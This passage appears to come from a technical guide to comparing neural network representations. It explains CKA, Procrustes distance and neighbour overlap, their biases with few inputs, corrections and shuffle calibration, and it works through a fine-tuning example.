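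The CKA and Procrustes rankings also agreed less on finer differences, with a correlation of 0.944 across all 27 representations but only 0.779 among the 16 trained and spectral ones. Much of the agreement therefore came from both measures separating trained models from untrained ones, as in Bo and colleagues' comparison of image networks.

Reporting each model at its best layer gives a model with many layers more chances of a high score than a fixed set of spectral features, which has only one. In the speech study, this selection accounted for 46 per cent of the margin. Comparing layers at the same relative depth, chosen in advance, reduces this advantage.

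### Reading the spectrum and the two scores

A layer's variance spectrum shows in advance how few components need to match for CKA to be high. If noise replaced all but the top components, CKA would equal their share of the summed squared variances. In the running example, with variances of 90, 5, 3 and 2 per cent, the first component alone would give a CKA of 0.995. In the invented layer with 768 components and variances of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the top ten would give a CKA of 0.94 but an NBS of only about 0.41.

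The next table shows how to read the scores together. "High" means close to the score between two training runs with different seeds, and "low" means well below it.

| CKA | Procrustes similarity | Likely explanation | How often to expect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The large components match, and so does most of the variance. | Common for closely related layers |
| High | Low | The large components match but many smaller ones don't. | Common when the spectrum is uneven |
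| Low | High | Most of the variance matches, but one layer has a concentrated component or a moderate outlier that the other lacks. | Rare when the spectrum is uneven |
| Low | Low | The large components differ, or one layer has a lot of added noise or extreme inputs. | Common for unrelated layers |

The third combination is rare because a high Procrustes score means that little variance is unmatched. When a few components hold most of the variance, they determine most of the kernel matrix, and the unmatched remainder can barely change it. Cloos and colleagues found no such case in the Siegel recordings. The combination can occur when the variance is spread over many components, as in the earlier example of 1,000 equal components and one new one. A researcher who finds this combination can look for a single component or input that only one layer has.

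Two high scores don't settle the matter either, because a small component that differs may hold the only information of interest.

### What each baseline is for

The three baselines measure different things. Scoring two random halves of the inputs shows how much the result depends on the choice of inputs. Training with another seed shows how much layers differ when only the seed changes, although models trained with different seeds can also behave differently, as the BERT models tested on HANS did. Shuffling the inputs of one layer breaks the pairing between the two sets of rows, so any remaining similarity comes from the shape of the data rather than from shared responses.

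A baseline has to use the same measure, number of inputs and preprocessing as the main comparison. Halving the inputs, for instance, raises the score that unrelated layers get by chance.

### Few inputs and many neurons

CKA can be far above zero for pure noise. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give its average over all shuffles of n inputs as

√(PR_X × PR_Y) / (n − 1)

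where PR_X and PR_Y are the participation ratios of the two layers. Random activations of 1,000 neurons on 1,000 inputs have a participation ratio of about 500, so two such layers have a CKA of about 0.50. If both layers become wider while the inputs stay the same, CKA approaches 1.

The diagonal of the kernel matrix causes this bias. It holds each input's inner product with itself, which is always positive. In a very wide layer of noise, these entries are much larger than all the others, so any two such layers have nearly the same kernel matrix after scaling.

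Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, recommend a correction that Kornblith and colleagues added to a later version of their paper. First set the diagonal of each kernel matrix to zero. Then replace every other entry aᵢⱼ with

aᵢⱼ − rᵢ/(n − 2) − rⱼ/(n − 2) + t/((n − 1)(n − 2))

where rᵢ is the sum of row i and t is the sum of all entries. The diagonal stays at zero. The cosine between the two resulting matrices is the corrected CKA, which ranges from −1 to 1. Its average over shuffles is exactly 0, and with 1,000 inputs it typically strays from 0 by only about 0.0014.

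Murphy and colleagues showed what the correction changes in practice by comparing two convolutional networks with brain scans of three people who had viewed the same 720 images. The primary visual cortex had about 1,000 measurement points per person, and one face-selective area had about 112. By the formula above, noise with 1,000 measurement points would score about twice as high against any given layer as noise with 112. Uncorrected CKA was only slightly higher for the real scans than for scans with the images shuffled, and it was no higher for magnetic recordings from other participants.

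Corrected CKA was zero for the shuffled data and slightly positive for the real scans. It also reproduced the known match of early visual areas with early network layers and later areas with later layers. For the magnetic recordings it stayed at zero, so the uncorrected scores for those recordings gave no evidence that the networks and the brain responded alike.

Procrustes distance has the same problem, and more severely. The next figures, which come from a calculation and not from a published study, apply to two layers of independent Gaussian noise:

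| Inputs | Neurons per layer | CKA | NBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

Increasing the number of inputs tenfold reduced CKA to about a fifth of its original value, but NBS only to about a third. The correction for CKA doesn't apply to NBS, because NBS is not a sum over pairs of inputs whose diagonal terms could be dropped.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, offer a method that works for any similarity score. They shuffle one layer's inputs, say 200 times, and recompute the score each time. They then sort these 200 scores together with the real one, s, and take the 191st of the 201 as a threshold τ. At most 5 per cent of unrelated pairs should exceed it. The calibrated score is

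(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or 0 if s is below τ. A perfect score stays at 1. On synthetic noise the calibrated scores stayed at zero whatever the width, and for CKA the results closely matched those of the correction described above.

Neither method changes how CKA weights components. In the running example, with 1,000 inputs, shuffling gives an average CKA of about 0.001, so calibration leaves CKA at 0.995 when noise has replaced the three small components. An uneven spectrum makes the shuffled baseline very low, so layers in which CKA is insensitive to the most components pass this test most easily.

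### Neighbour overlap

Neighbour overlap can catch changes that CKA and Procrustes distance both understate. It is the fraction of an input's k nearest neighbours in one layer that are also among its k nearest neighbours in the other, averaged over all inputs. For unrelated layers, the expected overlap is k/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs. Only the order of the distances matters, so a few extreme inputs can't dominate the score. Applying the same increasing function to all distances leaves the overlap unchanged but can lower CKA.

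Treny Ortega (2026) shows in *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* that measured similarity between models depends heavily on the level of detail. The study applied ten text-embedding models to the titles and abstracts of 500,000 scientific papers from 26 disciplines. When each discipline was represented by the average position of its papers, corrected CKA between models averaged 0.939. Averaging random groups of the same papers instead gave 0.627, so much of that score does not come from the disciplines. For individual papers within a discipline, corrected CKA averaged about 0.63, and two models shared only 30 per cent of a paper's 25 nearest neighbours from the same discipline and period.

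Procrustes distance ordered the pairs of models much as corrected CKA did, with an average rank correlation of 0.891, so using it instead would have changed little overall. Pairs with higher corrected CKA also tended to share more neighbours, with a correlation of 0.920. But a reader looking for related papers needs to know that most of the list changes with the model, and only neighbour overlap measures this directly.

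Nearest-neighbour overlap depends on the number of neighbours compared, k, relative to the number of inputs, n. Shi and colleagues measured it between image and language models on growing sets of captioned photographs. With k fixed at 10, the median overlap fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384, because each image's nearest neighbours were much closer to it and the test was therefore stricter. The overlap expected by chance fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the measured overlap rose from about twice chance to about 14 times chance. To compare datasets of different sizes, researchers should keep k/n the same. With that ratio fixed, the medians for k = 10 and k = 100 agreed to within 4 per cent.

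### A disagreement over calibrated scores

Gröger and colleagues used calibration to test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that networks' representations grow more alike as the networks become more capable, even between images and text. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images and took the highest score over all pairs of layers. Before calibration, scores rose with the language model's ability under every measure shown here. Calibration weakened this trend for CKA and Procrustes distance but not for neighbour overlap:

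| Measure | Correlation with ability, raw | Correlation with ability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

They conclude that models come to agree on which inputs are neighbours, while there is little evidence that their overall geometry converges.

Shi and colleagues dispute the second half of this conclusion. When the score is the maximum over many layers, the threshold τ depends on the pair of layers with the highest shuffled baseline. That baseline grows with the participation ratio. If it grows faster than raw CKA from one model to the next, calibration can remove or reverse a trend, even if the similarity at any given layer has increased.

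In a test on four families of language models, calibrating the highest CKA score changed its correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85 in LLaMA-1 and from 0.89 to −0.02 in BLOOMZ, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in Pythia. At a fixed layer, either halfway through the model or at the end, the correlation kept its sign after calibration in all four families. These trends are uncertain because two of the families had only three model sizes.

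This objection weakens the case against a shared overall geometry but doesn't show that one exists. The trends also depended on preprocessing. At the middle layer of BLOOMZ, omitting a step that clips extreme values changed the trends in both CKA and neighbour overlap from strongly positive to strongly negative. The safest course is to choose the layers in advance, use corrected CKA, and report results for more than one reasonable preprocessing method.

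### Removing components and extreme inputs

Removing the largest component from each layer separately and comparing what remains tests whether that component produced a high score. If the score stays high, it can't have come from that component alone, and if it falls sharply, the layers shared little else. The remaining components may be mostly noise, so the largest component should also be removed in the comparison between seeds.

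To check whether a few extreme inputs drive the score, one can remove the 1 per cent that lie farthest from the mean in either layer, subtract the column means again and recompute. With language models, the first token of each text is the obvious candidate for removal. A large rise or fall suggests that the score depends heavily on the removed inputs. The original score is still worth reporting, because the network may use the extreme activations.

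### One comparison from start to finish

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a language model and wants to know whether one layer still carries the information that separates positive from negative film reviews. She records the layer's activations on 1,000 reviews before and after fine-tuning. The original layer has the spectrum of the running example, with a participation ratio of 1.2. She does not know that fine-tuning has replaced the three small components with noise. For a baseline, she trains the original model again from another seed, since a model that had also been fine-tuned for another purpose would be a poor comparison. The retrained layer differs from the original only by noise in the largest component, equal to 1 per cent of the variance.

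| Compared with the original layer | CKA | NBS | Angular CKA | Angular Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned layer | 0.995 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Another seed | 0.989 | 0.995 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Fine-tuned layer, inputs shuffled | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Fine-tuned layer, largest component deleted | 0.003 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| Another seed, largest component deleted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

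A researcher using only CKA would conclude that fine-tuning had changed the layer less than a new seed does. Procrustes distance supports the opposite conclusion, with an angular similarity score of 0.71 for fine-tuning and 0.94 for the new seed. High CKA with low Procrustes similarity suggests that the large components match and the smaller ones don't. This is plausible here because the low participation ratio means that a few components account for most of the variance.

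The scores after shuffling show that the similarity is not a small-sample effect. Deleting the largest component reduces the fine-tuned layer's similarity to chance, so that similarity came from the deleted component. The layer from the other seed matches perfectly after the same deletion. Neighbour overlap is consistent with this, since a review keeps roughly one of its ten nearest neighbours after fine-tuning if the positions along each component are normally distributed.

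None of this shows whether the layer has lost the information about sentiment. If that information was in the small components, a probe's accuracy would drop from 80 per cent to about 50 per cent, and the CKA of 0.995 would have been misleading. If it was in the largest component, the probe would work as well as before, and CKA would have been the more useful measure.

### When CKA is the better choice

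CKA's weighting is an advantage when small components are mostly noise. When noise replaced fifty small components in the earlier example, CKA was 0.98 and NBS was 0.50. In brain recordings, much of the activity in such components may come from the equipment or the animal's movements, and a researcher interested in the shared signal would prefer CKA's score. Researchers can test whether a component is noise by repeating the same trials, because noise will not reproduce.

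An artificial network usually produces identical activations when given the same input again, so its small components are not measurement noise. They may still vary from seed to seed without affecting task performance. Training a probe on only the small components can show whether they contain useful information.

CKA also suits questions about coarse structure, such as whether two models arrange scientific disciplines the same way, or which layers of two networks correspond. Khaous and Wisniewski recount that measures that don't account for the sizes of components also make trained and untrained networks look similar.

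Noise can also lower CKA if it is large and affects only one layer. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) penalised similarity to a network they had already trained so that new networks would solve the same task differently. They rejected CKA as the penalty because a network could keep the old solution in some of its dimensions and fill the rest with irrelevant activity, which would push CKA arbitrarily close to 0.

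The effect depends on how the noise is spread. The next table starts from the running example and adds unrelated activity to one copy:

| Variance of the added activity | Directions it occupies | CKA | NBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the original | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Same as the original | 100 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Nine times the original | 1 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Nine times the original | 100 | 0.71 | 0.32 |

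Every copy still contains the original representation in full. CKA stays high when noise is spread thinly but falls when it is concentrated in one direction, while NBS falls by the same amount either way. Low scores on both measures therefore don't prove that two networks work differently. Qian and Pehlevan instead penalised how well linear regression could predict the old network's activity from the new network's. That score stays high as long as the old solution is present, so the same regression is a useful check when CKA is low.

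### Practical limits of Procrustes distance

A rotation can only map one space onto another of the same size, so layers of different widths need some preparation. Khaous and Wisniewski projected both representations down to a common number of dimensions, which the definition of Procrustes distance does not specify. Projection can hide the differences the measure is meant to detect. If noise replaces the three small components of the running example, NBS is 0.90, but it rises to 1 if a researcher then keeps only the top component of each layer.

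Adding columns of zeros to the narrower layer avoids this choice and loses no information. Computing NBS directly from the singular values of XᵀY does too, since XᵀY need not be square.

Procrustes distance also takes longer to compute than CKA because it needs all the singular values of XᵀY, and the time to find them grows roughly with the cube of the width. Comparing every layer of one 32-layer model with every layer of another takes 1,024 such calculations, and 200 shuffles of each pair would bring the total to more than 200,000.

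When the number of inputs, n, is smaller than the number of neurons, researchers can first rotate each layer into at most n − 1 dimensions without changing CKA or Procrustes distance. This makes the calculation much faster but doesn't remove the upward bias from having so few inputs. In large surveys, researchers can compute corrected CKA for all pairs of layers and reserve Procrustes distance and its shuffled baselines for the pairs that a conclusion depends on.
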